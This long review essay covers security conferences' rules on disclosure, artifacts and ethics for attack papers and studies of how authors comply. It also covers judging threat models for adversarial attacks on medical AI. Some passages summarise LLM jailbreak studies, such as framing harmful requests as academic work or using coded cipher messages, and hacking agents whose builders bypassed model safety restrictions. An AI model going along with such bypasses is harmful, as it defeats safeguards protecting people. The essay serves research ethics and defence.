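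In 2026, USENIX let authors specify whether an embargo should cover the whole paper or only parts, such as the title or abstract. Embargoes end when the symposium opens, so authors who find a flaw that will take two years to fix would need to submit later or leave out the dangerous details.

S&P's rule covers vulnerabilities in deployed systems, which leaves a gap for attacks on trained models. Researchers who attack only a public research model may have no vendor to notify, even though the attack might transfer to commercial products.

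### Attack code and the demand for artifacts

USENIX introduced an open-science policy in 2025 and tightened it in 2026 by requiring authors to share their artifacts at submission. An attack paper's artifacts may include working attack code, which its authors may have good reason to withhold.

As an exception, the 2026 policy let authors withhold artifacts to stop people misusing an attack before defences were in place, provided they explained this in a separate appendix. They could also cite licensing restrictions or possible harm to study subjects. In its call for artifacts, USENIX named zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that have no fix yet, as something authors might withhold, but it still expected them to share their other artifacts. A team could therefore withhold its attack code and release its test results and analysis scripts.

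Other USENIX pages describe the policy differently. Under the *Ethics and open science policy*, a paper is rejected immediately, even after conditional acceptance, if its artifacts are not shared publicly and permanently. The page mentions no exception. Under the *Submission instructions*, reviewers judge the authors' reason for withholding an artifact. If the reviewers find the reason insufficient, the authors must submit the artifact or have their paper rejected. Authors with dangerous code would have been wise to ask the chairs first.

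Under the 2026 rules, if authors provided an artifact at submission, USENIX would accept the paper only if that artifact stayed publicly available. Read literally, this meant that authors could not show reviewers their attack code without also making it public.

For 2027, USENIX asks authors to give reviewers their artifacts if at all possible and to note which ones will stay private. It accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for withholding them from the public. Only the assigned committee members may see the material, and they must treat it as confidentially as the paper. Reviewers can now test a dangerous attack without its authors having to publish the code, although later readers still have to trust the reviewers.

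ACM CCS has a similar exception that allows authors to withhold material because of disclosure concerns or the risk of releasing an attack too early. It encourages them to provide partial, synthetic or redacted versions instead. But reviewers may reject the paper if they cannot evaluate a central claim without the missing material and find the reason for withholding it unconvincing. IEEE S&P and NDSS encourage authors to share artifacts but do not require it, so authors can withhold attack code more easily.

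An attack paper can leak while it is under confidential review. On 16 January 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in HotCRP, the submission site many conferences use, and downloaded the PDFs and attachments of about 500 papers submitted to CCS. According to HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026), the flaw let any author download other authors' documents, but not choose which paper they came from. ACM CCS (2026) contacted the affected authors and invited anyone who suspected their ideas had been stolen to get in touch. For an attack paper, the greater danger is that someone will learn about an unfixed flaw in the system the paper attacks. This is a good reason to tell the vendor before submitting, even where the rules allow a delay.

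The four conferences' current rules compare as follows.

| | USENIX Security 2027 | IEEE S&P 2027 | NDSS Symposium 2027 | ACM CCS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | Strongly encouraged | Required, but can be "None" | Optional | Required if the work may raise concerns |
| Telling the vendor | On discovery, unless there is a good case for delay (2026 guidelines) | By the rebuttal deadline | Plan expected for high-impact flaws; no deadline | No deadline of its own; refers to USENIX's 2026 policy |
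| Threat model for attacks on machine learning | Four parts | No separate rule | No separate rule | Four parts, and must be plausible in practice |
| Attack code | Reviewers should see it if possible; can stay private | Sharing encouraged | Sharing encouraged after acceptance | Required if central to the results; exceptions and redaction allowed |
| Who examines flagged papers | Ethics committee | Ethics committee | Ethics Review Board | Track chairs |

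Conferences also borrow rules from one another. The *Call for Papers* for ACNS, a smaller security conference, contains a vulnerability disclosure rule adapted from IEEE S&P. S&P's policy on authors' use of generative AI is in turn based on that of IEEE SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security. A change at one large conference can therefore affect authors at several others.

### What an ethics committee can decide

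Research ethics committees only advise. The one at IEEE S&P can suggest rejection to the programme chairs, while at NDSS the programme committee as a whole may reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX has kept its ethics committee for 2027, although the appendix is now optional.

The chairs can also accept a controversial paper and attach a statement about its ethics. Hantke and colleagues note that some conferences have done this. The 2015 Encore paper was published with such a statement. Its method of measuring internet censorship had raised concerns about the safety of users in countries with repressive governments. A statement can warn other researchers, but it may also suggest that a conference will overlook bad conduct if the results are interesting enough. Readers who find a preprint may never see the statement.

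An ethics committee normally sees only the papers that reviewers flag, so a reviewer who concentrates on the technical work may let an ethical problem through. At S&P and NDSS, the ethics committee's members come from the programme committee. USENIX added philosophers to its committee in 2025 and paired them with technical members to review papers.

The research is over by the time a paper reaches the committee. The committee can still ask whether the authors have told the vendor, and authors can often fix this kind of problem during the rebuttal, but it cannot undo harm that an experiment has already done to someone. Hantke and colleagues heard that a service once gave researchers ethical advice before they submitted, but that it closed because few people used it.

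A conference committee cannot make a vendor fix a flaw, and it cannot stop authors from posting a preprint or sending a rejected paper elsewhere. Its influence comes mainly from authors' wish to have their papers accepted.

### How the rules arose

Much of the early debate was about botnets, networks of computers that criminals have taken over. By 2009, researchers were arguing about whether it was acceptable to infiltrate them. This debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012, an ethical framework for research on information and communication technology. A companion volume followed in 2013.

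The report has four principles. Respect for persons concerns people's right to make their own decisions, including whether to take part in research. Beneficence means weighing harms against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the risks and who gains. The fourth principle is respect for law and the public interest. USENIX's guidelines connect respect for persons with rights-based ethics and beneficence with consequentialism. An author who applies both principles may therefore face the same disagreement that arose over the implant whose maker had closed.

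Hantke and colleagues traced how these ideas reached the conferences by analysing 99 calls for papers from 1998 to 2025. Of these, 28 came from USENIX Security, 25 from NDSS, 24 from IEEE S&P and 22 from CCS. The researchers also read 12 messages from USENIX chairs and 37 forms that reviewers had to fill in. Two people independently labelled every passage about ethics in the calls and messages, and agreed 96.9% of the time.

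USENIX Security was the first of the four conferences to mention research ethics, with a single sentence in its 2013 call for papers. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. None of them mentioned the Menlo Report until S&P in 2022, ten years after the report was published. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees thought the report gave too little practical guidance and focused too much on the problems of its time. The US government has since marked it as archived, but S&P and NDSS still recommend it to authors in their 2027 calls.

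In the best-known controversy, researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted vulnerable code changes, or "hypocrite commits", to the Linux kernel without first getting its maintainers' consent. IEEE S&P accepted the resulting paper for its 2021 conference, but the authors withdrew it after kernel developers objected. The dispute was mostly about the researchers experimenting on the maintainers without their knowledge.

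In 2022, S&P and USENIX set up the first research ethics committees. The one at USENIX was fairly informal at first. The chairs asked 15 experienced programme committee members to look at possible problems. Nine of the 20 people whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned the "hypocrite commits" paper when explaining why ethics had become more important. One senior researcher thought the paper had only sped up a change already happening. Submissions also more than doubled after 2020, and the conferences could no longer rely on everyone discussing each paper in one room.

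USENIX made ethics sections compulsory in 2025. That year's *Announcement and Call for Papers* lists new ethics guidelines and the open-science policy among its main changes, and gives authors an extra page for the additional material. The requirement surprised many authors, and many papers were rejected in the first round because they lacked the section. USENIX kept the requirement in 2026 and asked for a stakeholder analysis by default. By July 2026, it had made the ethics appendix optional for 2027, according to its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026).

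It is hard to tell how much the rules changed what researchers do. Hantke and colleagues searched papers published from 2000 to 2024 for terms such as "ethical considerations" and "institutional review". These terms were largely absent until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of papers at the four conferences, ranging from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX. The researchers found no clear change in the trend after the Menlo Report or after each conference first mentioned ethics. Part of the increase may come from an increase in studies with human participants, where ethical review was already common. The search could not show whether authors had reported flaws in time.

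In their calls for papers, conferences often used to tell authors to mention a university review board's approval. ACM CCS now says that approval is neither strictly necessary nor always enough, and expects authors to reason about the ethics themselves. This suits attack papers, because a study of a diagnostic model may put patients at risk once published even if it involved no human participants.

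### Machine-learning conferences

Security conferences reject some papers on attacks against AI models because the work has too little to do with the security of real systems. NDSS may reject a paper without review if its main contribution is to AI or machine learning. The ACM ASIACCS 2027 *Call for Papers* discourages submissions that focus primarily on machine learning. Researchers with such papers are likely to try a machine-learning conference, where the forms mostly cover social impact in general terms.

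In 2025, NeurIPS asked authors in its checklist about broader impacts and about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. ICML required a statement on a paper's potential impact and supplied a standard sentence for authors who had nothing particular to highlight. ACL, the main conference on language processing, asked authors in its checklist whether they had discussed the potential risks of their work, and ICLR invited an optional ethics statement. These forms did not require an attack to be realistic or set a deadline for telling a vendor about a flaw, and an author could answer every question honestly without having contacted the vendor.

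Checklists are quick to complete. Several of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees wanted security conferences to adopt one like that of NeurIPS, partly so that fewer papers would fail on a formality. A checklist for attack papers could include a direct question about whether and when the authors told the vendor.

### Medical and neural engineering journals

Medical journals wrote their detailed ethical rules mainly for research on patients. JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine belong to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose shared recommendations cover topics such as protecting participants, registering clinical trials and declaring conflicts of interest. The recommendations contain no procedure for telling a manufacturer about a security flaw and no test of whether an attack is realistic. Related journals such as NEJM AI and The Lancet Digital Health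 can add their own requirements.

Under Nature Portfolio's more general policy, editors can seek outside advice if publishing a paper might threaten security, and the journal's editor then decides whether to publish. This gives the editor more formal power than a conference ethics committee has, but the policy has no rule on when authors should contact a vendor.

The word "embargo" can also cause confusion at journals, where it usually means that reporters may read a paper early if they publish nothing before a set date. This kind of embargo coordinates news coverage but does not ensure that a manufacturer has time to prepare a fix. Before submitting an attack on a BCI decoder to a neural engineering journal, researchers should ask the editor whether the journal can delay publication until patients have some protection.

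## What published papers report and what reviewers say

Written rules don't show what authors do, so some researchers have read large numbers of published papers and counted how many discuss ethics or mention notifying a vendor. Others have interviewed authors and reviewers.

### Security papers from 2024

Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024, when none of the four required an ethics section. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers. Of the other 315, 270 had a separate ethics section and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere. Vulnerability disclosure came up in 257 papers, and 159 weighed risks against benefits.

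| Conference (2024) | Papers | No ethics discussion | Mention disclosing a vulnerability | Weigh risks and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 416 | 273 (66%) | 118 (28%) | 79 (19%) |
| IEEE S&P | 269 | 194 (72%) | 54 (20%) | 32 (12%) |
| NDSS | 140 | 111 (79%) | 33 (24%) | 16 (11%) |
| ACM CCS | 329 | 261 (79%) | 52 (16%) | 32 (10%) |
| All four | 1,154 | 839 (73%) | 257 (22%) | 159 (14%) |

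The 73% is less worrying than it looks because most of those papers offered proofs, system designs or ways of detecting flaws, and did not report a specific vulnerability. Someone who proves a theorem about encryption, for example, usually has nobody to notify.

For the same reason, the 22% is not a compliance rate. To work out how often authors told the vendor about a flaw, we would need to know how many papers had found one. Sri Ramulu and colleagues had a label for papers that discussed a vulnerability without discussing disclosure, but their results tables leave out the number of papers with that label.

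The figure for weighing risks and benefits is probably too high, because it includes some papers that only stated that the research had harmed nobody, along with those whose authors argued that the benefits of disclosing a flaw outweighed the harms.

Authors were much more likely to discuss ethics if their study involved people. Of the 116 papers with human participants, 102 discussed it (88%), compared with 213 of the other 1,038 papers (21%). A team that uses existing images to attack an AI system that reads scans would normally belong to the second group, even though its results could affect far more people than a typical user study.

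In the study by Sri Ramulu and colleagues, three researchers labelled the first 30 papers together. Two of them then worked independently, meeting after every 30 papers to settle doubtful cases. After 460 papers, only one person read each paper, though the lead author checked a random 10% of the total. Most of the labels therefore depend on one reader's judgement. The overall result is still believable because a keyword search by Hantke and colleagues gave a broadly similar one. The search found ethics terms in 22.3% of the 2024 papers, while Sri Ramulu and colleagues found ethics discussions in 27%, and a human reader would likely find somewhat more than a keyword search.

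### Attacks on language technology

Lent and colleagues looked at 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks and defences for language technology. Of these, 41 did not discuss ethics, and none stated that its authors had carried out coordinated disclosure.

The researchers searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". They left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid influencing the results. The sample had 80 papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They estimate that this covers at least 35% of the security papers at the field's main conferences. To find disclosures, they read the sections where authors would be likely to mention one, then searched the whole paper for words such as "contact" and "company". They could have missed an unusually worded statement, but they probably didn't miss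 one in all 80 papers.

Many of these authors had no obvious vendor to tell. Some attacked small models they had trained for the purpose, and others attacked BERT or RoBERTa, older language models that anyone can download. Lent and colleagues argue that researchers could still have reported their findings to Google and Meta, which released these two models, because both models remain in wide use. But neither company can recall the copies that other people have downloaded and adapted. If a hospital supplier has built a tool for sorting patients' notes on top of BERT, the supplier needs the warning, but the researchers probably don't know that the supplier exists. A report to Google could at least lead to a warning on BERT's download page.

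Researchers who attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, did not say in their papers whether they had told the company. This omission is harder to excuse because the company can change its model.

The authors in the sample also disagreed about whether their work could do harm. Misuse by criminals came up in 37% of the papers, most often those about backdoors. Some authors, especially those proposing a defence, said their work carried no risk. Others pointed out that an attacker could study a published defence to find a way round it.

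About 36% of the papers had no usable code, because the authors had not released any, the link was broken or the repository was empty. Lent and colleagues criticize the field for this because defenders then have to rebuild the attack before they can test their own systems. But withholding the code may be the right decision when the attack still works on a product in use. The 36% figure does not separate authors who withheld code for this reason from those who never got around to uploading it.

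### AI agents built for hacking

For *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) searched the literature in June 2026 and examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. Each presented a system in which a language model plans and carries out attacks on computers by itself. Anyone who obtains such a system could use it to attack a hospital network.

Happe and Cito checked each paper against eleven criteria drawn from the Menlo Report and the 2026 conference rules. Happe labelled the papers, two AI models labelled them again, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

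Thirty-one of the papers (57%) acknowledged that criminals could misuse their system. Only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or advising defenders on how to stop this kind of agent. Including general security advice raises the number to 17. By contrast, 49 papers (91%) described precautions to stop the agent from damaging the researchers' own test environment.

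Coordinated disclosure hardly came up, because the agents mostly used known techniques on test machines. Only one paper reported new vulnerabilities, and its authors told the vendors. In nine papers, researchers bypassed a language model's safety restrictions to make it cooperate, but none of these papers mentioned reporting this to the model's provider. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see these bypasses as a by-product of the work rather than a finding.

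*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks against models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, defends its decision not to notify any vendor before publication. It argues that the successful approaches, such as presenting a harmful request as academic work, were already widely known. The exact prompts are available only on request. This is reasonable if the companies already know about the jailbreaks. But a company may not know that a familiar technique still works on a particular model, and would probably want to be told.

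None of the three counts gives separate figures for attacks on medical AI or neural devices. Authors in those fields may do better, because a device usually has an identifiable manufacturer. They may do worse if they come from medical imaging or neuroscience and have never had to report a security flaw.

### How researchers and reviewers judge harm

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, from PhD students to professors, many of whom had reviewed papers. Hantke and colleagues interviewed ten junior researchers and ten senior ones, nearly all of whom had chaired a programme or ethics committee. People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and both samples are too small to show how common an opinion is.

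Most of the 24 described ethical research as balancing harm against benefit. One said that avoiding a little harm could even be unethical if accepting it would do a lot of good. But some ruled out certain things whatever the benefit, such as experimenting on people without their consent. Few had any formal training in ethics. They relied mainly on instinct, experience and what they had learned from supervisors and colleagues.

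Researchers also differed over whose harm matters. One chose not to publish true findings about companies' questionable marketing claims because they would damage those businesses. Applying that reasoning to medical devices would protect the manufacturer and leave patients at risk. A manufacturer's lost sales belong in a stakeholder analysis, but they are a weak reason to keep a dangerous flaw quiet after the manufacturer has had a fair chance to fix it.

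Researchers who want to report a flaw can have difficulty finding the right person to tell. One interviewee said it is sometimes unclear which software library contains the flaw, and that the developers' email addresses can be hard to find. Another had worked on a fix with the vulnerable system's maintainers as soon as the team realised what it had found.

Reviewers have to judge all this from what the authors write. One interviewee said that reviewers cannot tell whether research was done ethically, only whether the authors dealt with the ethical issues in the paper. Another considered a poor explanation an ethical problem in itself. Reviewers outside their specialism may also have to trust the authors' account of the benefits. A security expert who has never worked in a radiology department would have similar trouble judging a claim that staff would notice an altered scan.

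Hantke and colleagues' interviewees thought the field had the most experience with coordinated disclosure and could have the clearest rules for it. Some still wanted to allow exceptions, such as for vendors that had broken embargoes and for hardware makers whose products take a long time to develop. Implant manufacturers would often be in the second group.

### Where they disagree

Researchers disagree most about what to do with valuable results obtained unethically. One person interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues wanted such papers rejected at once. Another would publish nearly everything, so others could learn from the mistakes. A third thought rejection wouldn't help, because the harm had already happened and the authors would submit the paper elsewhere.

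The interviewees agreed more about papers whose publication would do harm, for example by revealing confidential information, and thought that these should not be published. A paper describing a working attack on an implant that nobody can update arguably belongs in the same category. However, one junior researcher who spoke to Hantke and colleagues argued that rejecting a paper leaves its authors to look for a defence alone, while publishing it would put many more people to work on the problem. That is a good argument if a defence is possible and other researchers can find one before criminals use the attack.

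Decisions can also depend on where authors send their paper. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees had seen one of the four leading conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Reviewers' assumptions about other countries cause problems too. In Sri Ramulu and colleagues' study, one researcher complained that an apparently American reviewer had objected to a study after wrongly assuming that students at the researcher's university shared rooms. Another criticised colleagues who insist that ethics is clear-cut but would condemn an attack on an American company's firewall and approve of one on China's national firewall.

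Hantke and colleagues asked their interviewees to rate possible improvements from 1 to 5. Adding outside ethics experts to the committees scored 4.60 on average, as did guidance written for particular research methods. A single ethics committee for all four conferences scored 4.00. The researchers had told interviewees to ignore practical obstacles, so the scores reflect their preferences more than their willingness to do the work. Interviewees suggested philosophers, sociologists and lawyers as the outside experts. To review research on an attack on a BCI, a committee would also need someone who treats the patients.

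### Compulsory sections and formulaic text

Some researchers worry that authors who have to write about ethics will use stock phrases. One person interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues thought that requiring an ethics section in every paper would make all those sections less valuable.

USENIX Security required papers to include an ethics section in 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly for lacking one. The programme chairs reported rejecting 350 of 2,385 submissions that year for breaking the submission rules, with 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. If the 20% refers to those 245 papers, the first cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions, and the second cycle's rejection rate for breaking the rules was at most about 9%.

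Authors had evidently learned to include the section, and USENIX may have made the requirement easier to follow. Its revised instructions for 2025 listed the main changes, including those made since the first cycle, and one was that ethics and open science must each have their own section. But these figures are weak evidence of how researchers behaved, because a team could have told every affected vendor and still had its paper rejected for a missing heading.

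More than half of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them think about their research. One had thought about ethics more for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that work as a starting point for new papers. But a former programme chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the requirement, mainly because of the automatic rejections. Six interviewees thought that some work, such as cryptographic theory, did not need a detailed ethics discussion, and some researchers in these areas were unsure what to write.

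The fear of formulaic text has some basis. Two junior researchers admitted to copying their ethics text from other papers or having a language model write it. A senior interviewee compared strict ethics rules to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. Another senior researcher expected the problem to fade as authors got used to the requirement, and was addressing it in review comments.

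Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping ethics sections compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors would answer four short questions taken from USENIX's 2026 guidelines and could then declare that their paper needed no further discussion. USENIX has instead made its ethics appendix optional for 2027.

For attack papers, what a section must contain probably matters more than whether it is compulsory. Happe and Cito predict that many authors could satisfy the 2026 rules by describing possible harms without doing anything to prevent them. They want conferences to ask which concrete steps the authors took and what risk remains. A date on which someone contacted a manufacturer is harder to reuse from another paper than a paragraph about the dangers of misuse, because copying the date would mean lying.

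### Practicality and novelty

There is less evidence on how reviewers decide whether an attack is realistic. For an earlier study, "Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system", Soneji and colleagues (2022) interviewed experts about how they review papers for leading security conferences. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues' summary, the study found that reviews were inconsistent, subjective and partly random, and that reviewers' roles were poorly defined. The study is four years old, and conferences have since changed their procedures and grown considerably. But reviewers still have to use their own judgement when a rule asks for a "plausible" threat model, and there is no obvious reason to think they have become more consistent.

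The planned questions in the two later interview studies were about ethics and didn't cover how reviewers decide whether an attacker could really get the access that a paper assumes. One of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees did complain that much cryptography research has too little connection with the real world, and wished that more of it raised ethical problems, because that would mean it affected someone.

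The best recent account of how reviewers judge novelty comes from one reviewer, mohannadcse, who saw many papers on real vulnerabilities fail because they offered no general lesson. This gives authors a reason to present a flaw in one product as a weakness in a whole class of systems. That claim is sometimes true, but it needs tests on several systems, and a reviewer who doesn't insist on them may reward exaggeration.

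Reviewers can also miss that a test favors the authors' own method. Another interviewee in Sri Ramulu and colleagues' study tried to reproduce a result and found that the authors had carefully built their benchmark to make their tool look good. The same could happen with a paper on an attack against medical AI if its authors chose the images or the model on which the attack worked best.

### Rejected papers and unseen disclosures

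Counts of published papers leave out most of what reviewers see. Of the 20 submissions that mohannadcse reviewed, 18 would be missing from a count of that year's proceedings. Some of those 18 may have been rejected because their authors told nobody about the vulnerabilities, while others may have been rejected for unrelated reasons even though their authors told vendors promptly. Reviews are confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell which.

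Several of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees had dropped research ideas because they could find no ethical way to carry them out. One had wanted to recreate sophisticated cyberattacks but could not see how to do so ethically on a university network. Good judgement of this kind doesn't appear in published papers, so they may make the field look more careless than it is.

Hantke and colleagues suggest that conferences publish anonymised accounts of papers they reject on ethical grounds. Authors would learn where the limits are, but an account of an attack on a rare implant might identify the device while it was still vulnerable. A more modest step is to publish information about the review process as a whole. The chairs of USENIX Security 2026 released a transparency report between that year's two submission cycles.

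Published papers that mention disclosure may still give readers little information about how well it went. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that use coded messages, gives more detail than most. The researchers wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but received no meaningful feedback. They found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic, so they emailed individual safety researchers whose addresses appeared on the company's papers, and one replied. They reported the attack to OpenAI through a form on 20 May, and its support team thanked them and passed the findings on. The researchers said they were withholding their findings for the time being to give the companies time to respond.

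A count like Sri Ramulu and colleagues' would record all of this as a single mark in the disclosure column. An author who sent one vague email the night before the submission deadline would get the same mark, and so might *ADVERSA*, which has a section headed "Responsible Disclosure" explaining why its author told no vendor. Authors who reported a flaw carefully but didn't mention the report in their paper would get no mark. For a medical device, a useful record would include the dates of the report and the reply, whether the manufacturer could reproduce the attack, and whether patients had any protection by the time the paper came out.

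## How to judge whether a threat model is proportionate

To judge whether a threat model is plausible, reviewers can start by writing the attack formally, because each symbol then stands for an assumption they can check.

### The assumptions behind an evasion attack

An evasion attack is one that uses an adversarial example. Let f be the model and f(x) its output for an input x, such as "urgent" for a particular chest X-ray. The attacker's task is then:

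Find x′ in A(x) such that f(x′) ≠ f(x), given knowledge K and at most Q queries.

A(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker could use. K is what the attacker knows about the model. Q is the query budget, the number of inputs the attacker can submit while seeing the model's answers. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer, t, must find an x′ for which f(x′) = t, which is usually harder than causing any wrong answer.

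In much of the research on images, A(x) contains every image within a small distance ε of the original. Under one common measure of distance, no pixel may change by more than ε. A typical ε is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white.

Each of these choices is also a claim about what a real attacker could do. Suppose a paper describes an attack that makes tiny pixel changes to medical scans, using full knowledge of the model that reads them. In a hospital, an attacker would need a copy of the model and a way to change the image after the scanner produced it. The formula doesn't cover how the attacker would get either one, so the authors have to explain that separately.

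Enlarging A(x), K or Q can only help the attacker. An attack that works with ten queries and no inside knowledge will also work for someone who has a thousand queries and a copy of the model, but the reverse may not be true. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact to spot bad tests. If a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than a weaker one, it probably hasn't been tested properly.

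In practice, f should be the whole system. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) note that someone who knows everything about a model but nothing about the software that prepares its inputs has only limited knowledge of the system. They also found that researchers use the "box" labels inconsistently. For example, one paper used "grey-box" for an attacker who knew everything except the training data, while another used "white-box" for an attacker with the same knowledge. They recommend stating what the attacker knows about each component, whether the attacker can read or change it, and exactly what output the attacker sees.

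### Easier ways to get the same result

Gilmer and colleagues examined research on defences against small changes to images. Many of these papers presented the changes as a security threat, often with the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

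Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they could submit. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep the match watchable but can crop the picture as much as viewers will tolerate. A spammer can write any message that still carries the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything. The researchers looked for a real case in which the attacker's altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none.

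In medical imaging, a radiologist may look at the same scan as the software, but normally has no untouched copy for comparison. The altered scan therefore only has to look like a genuine one, which gives the attacker many more options than a limit of 3% per pixel. The usual distance measures are also a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it is a large change by most of these measures.

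Cruder changes can be easy to make as well as effective. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for a handwritten-digit classifier by drawing a line across each image at a random angle. They needed no access to the model's internals, and it took a median of six queries to cause a mistake.

An attacker can also change nothing and wait for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Many defences make such mistakes more likely because they reduce accuracy on normal inputs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) calculates when such a defence is worthwhile. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence is worthwhile only if it reduces accuracy by no more than the model's normal accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, the limit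 is 0.95 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that every attack on the undefended model succeeds, and it ignores the cost of training the defended one. In medicine, a deliberately caused error may do more harm than an ordinary one. If it did ten times as much harm, the same reasoning would allow an accuracy loss of about 8.7 points. But if only one scan in 100,000 were an attack, the limit would fall below 0.01 points, and almost any loss of accuracy would harm more patients than the defence protected.

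Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of the paper's argument. He thought a model's ordinary error rate was not enough to judge its security, because it also matters whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The objection is fair, since a scan reader that misses one tumour in fifty at random is safer from attack than one that misses as many overall but does so whenever a particular mark appears in the corner of the scan.

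### What real attackers seem to do

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the records of a company that detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the company's AI system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was unsure about 9,174 of them. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 possible adversarial examples. In those 100, the attackers had mostly used simple tricks of a kind phishers have used for decades, such as blurring or cropping the imitated company's logo or leaving out its name.

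The researchers couldn't be certain that nobody had computed gradients, the calculations behind a typical white-box attack, since the resulting page may look much the same either way. In the slides for their 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also excluded any attack that worked perfectly, because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about, and such an attack would have made the detector confident that the page was safe.

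Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook blocks spam. Its system first checks whether a program is posting automatically, whether the account is genuine and whether it behaves like a normal user's. After these checks, it examines the content, which is the step most research papers attack. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible, so each query reveals much less than it would in a laboratory. A hospital tool that shows its results only to staff would reveal even less to an outsider.

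Query counts can also mislead as a measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed entrant needed 608. But the winners were two people who finished on day 42, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see what others did, so this comparison exaggerates the difference in effort. It still shows why a paper should report the time and expertise an attack took.

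Researchers have rarely tested complete systems. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems, and 27% didn't mention costs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly calls gradient-based attacks impractical against systems that monitor networks for intruders, because a real attacker can't see the model's gradients and outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query it.

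### The attack on a hospital's access monitor

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of criticism to a healthcare paper that USENIX Security published in 2023. That healthcare paper describes an attack on a model that checks a hospital's access logs for staff who open patient records without a good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to see a particular record and opens other records in a pattern that makes the forbidden access look normal. The attack works only if the model doesn't flag the extra requests either.

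The attack assumes white-box access to the model. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get this access, since the hospital's IT staff would normally run the monitoring system. Asking for it would look suspicious, and if someone in IT were helping, the two of them could bypass the monitor without the attack.

The attacker also has to know what other staff have been opening. With the complete logs, the attack hid the forbidden access 77% of the time and the extra requests 100% of the time. With partial logs, these figures fell to 70% and 25%. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that even the partial logs contain about 24,700 accesses a week, and that a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140 of them.

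That estimate is rough, because a doctor may open a record several times or notice what colleagues are doing, and the number of patients seen is not the number of records opened. Even so, it's hard to see how these differences would make up for a gap of more than 24,000. The objection about white-box access is stronger because it doesn't depend on any estimate. The attacker's goal is believable, but the paper gives them knowledge that someone in their job would be unlikely to have.

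Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers are too lenient with attacks, which only have to work once, and too strict with defences, which have to withstand every attack a reviewer can imagine. Among the evasion papers at IEEE S&P and USENIX Security in 2023, they counted 21 on attacks and four on defences. The imbalance could also mean that good defences are harder to build.

Researchers tested whether a system could detect an attack in progress. Their black-box attack on a small image classifier needed about 63 queries on average, many of them nearly identical. Without monitoring, it succeeded in all 100 trials. When a detector compared each query with the previous 50, the attack succeeded in only 24. An attacker could still succeed almost every time by putting enough harmless queries between the similar ones that the detector no longer compared them, but this made the attack slower and more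 expensive.

The detector raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice commands. Chest X-rays look much more alike than holiday photographs, so a hospital would have to repeat this test on its own images before relying on such a detector.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues tested deployed systems with millions of users and found that even attackers who knew the software and the model thoroughly seldom succeeded on their first attempt. They suggest that systems stop answering after several suspicious inputs. A hospital tool couldn't simply refuse to read scans, but it could send them straight to a radiologist.

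### Why researchers still test the worst case

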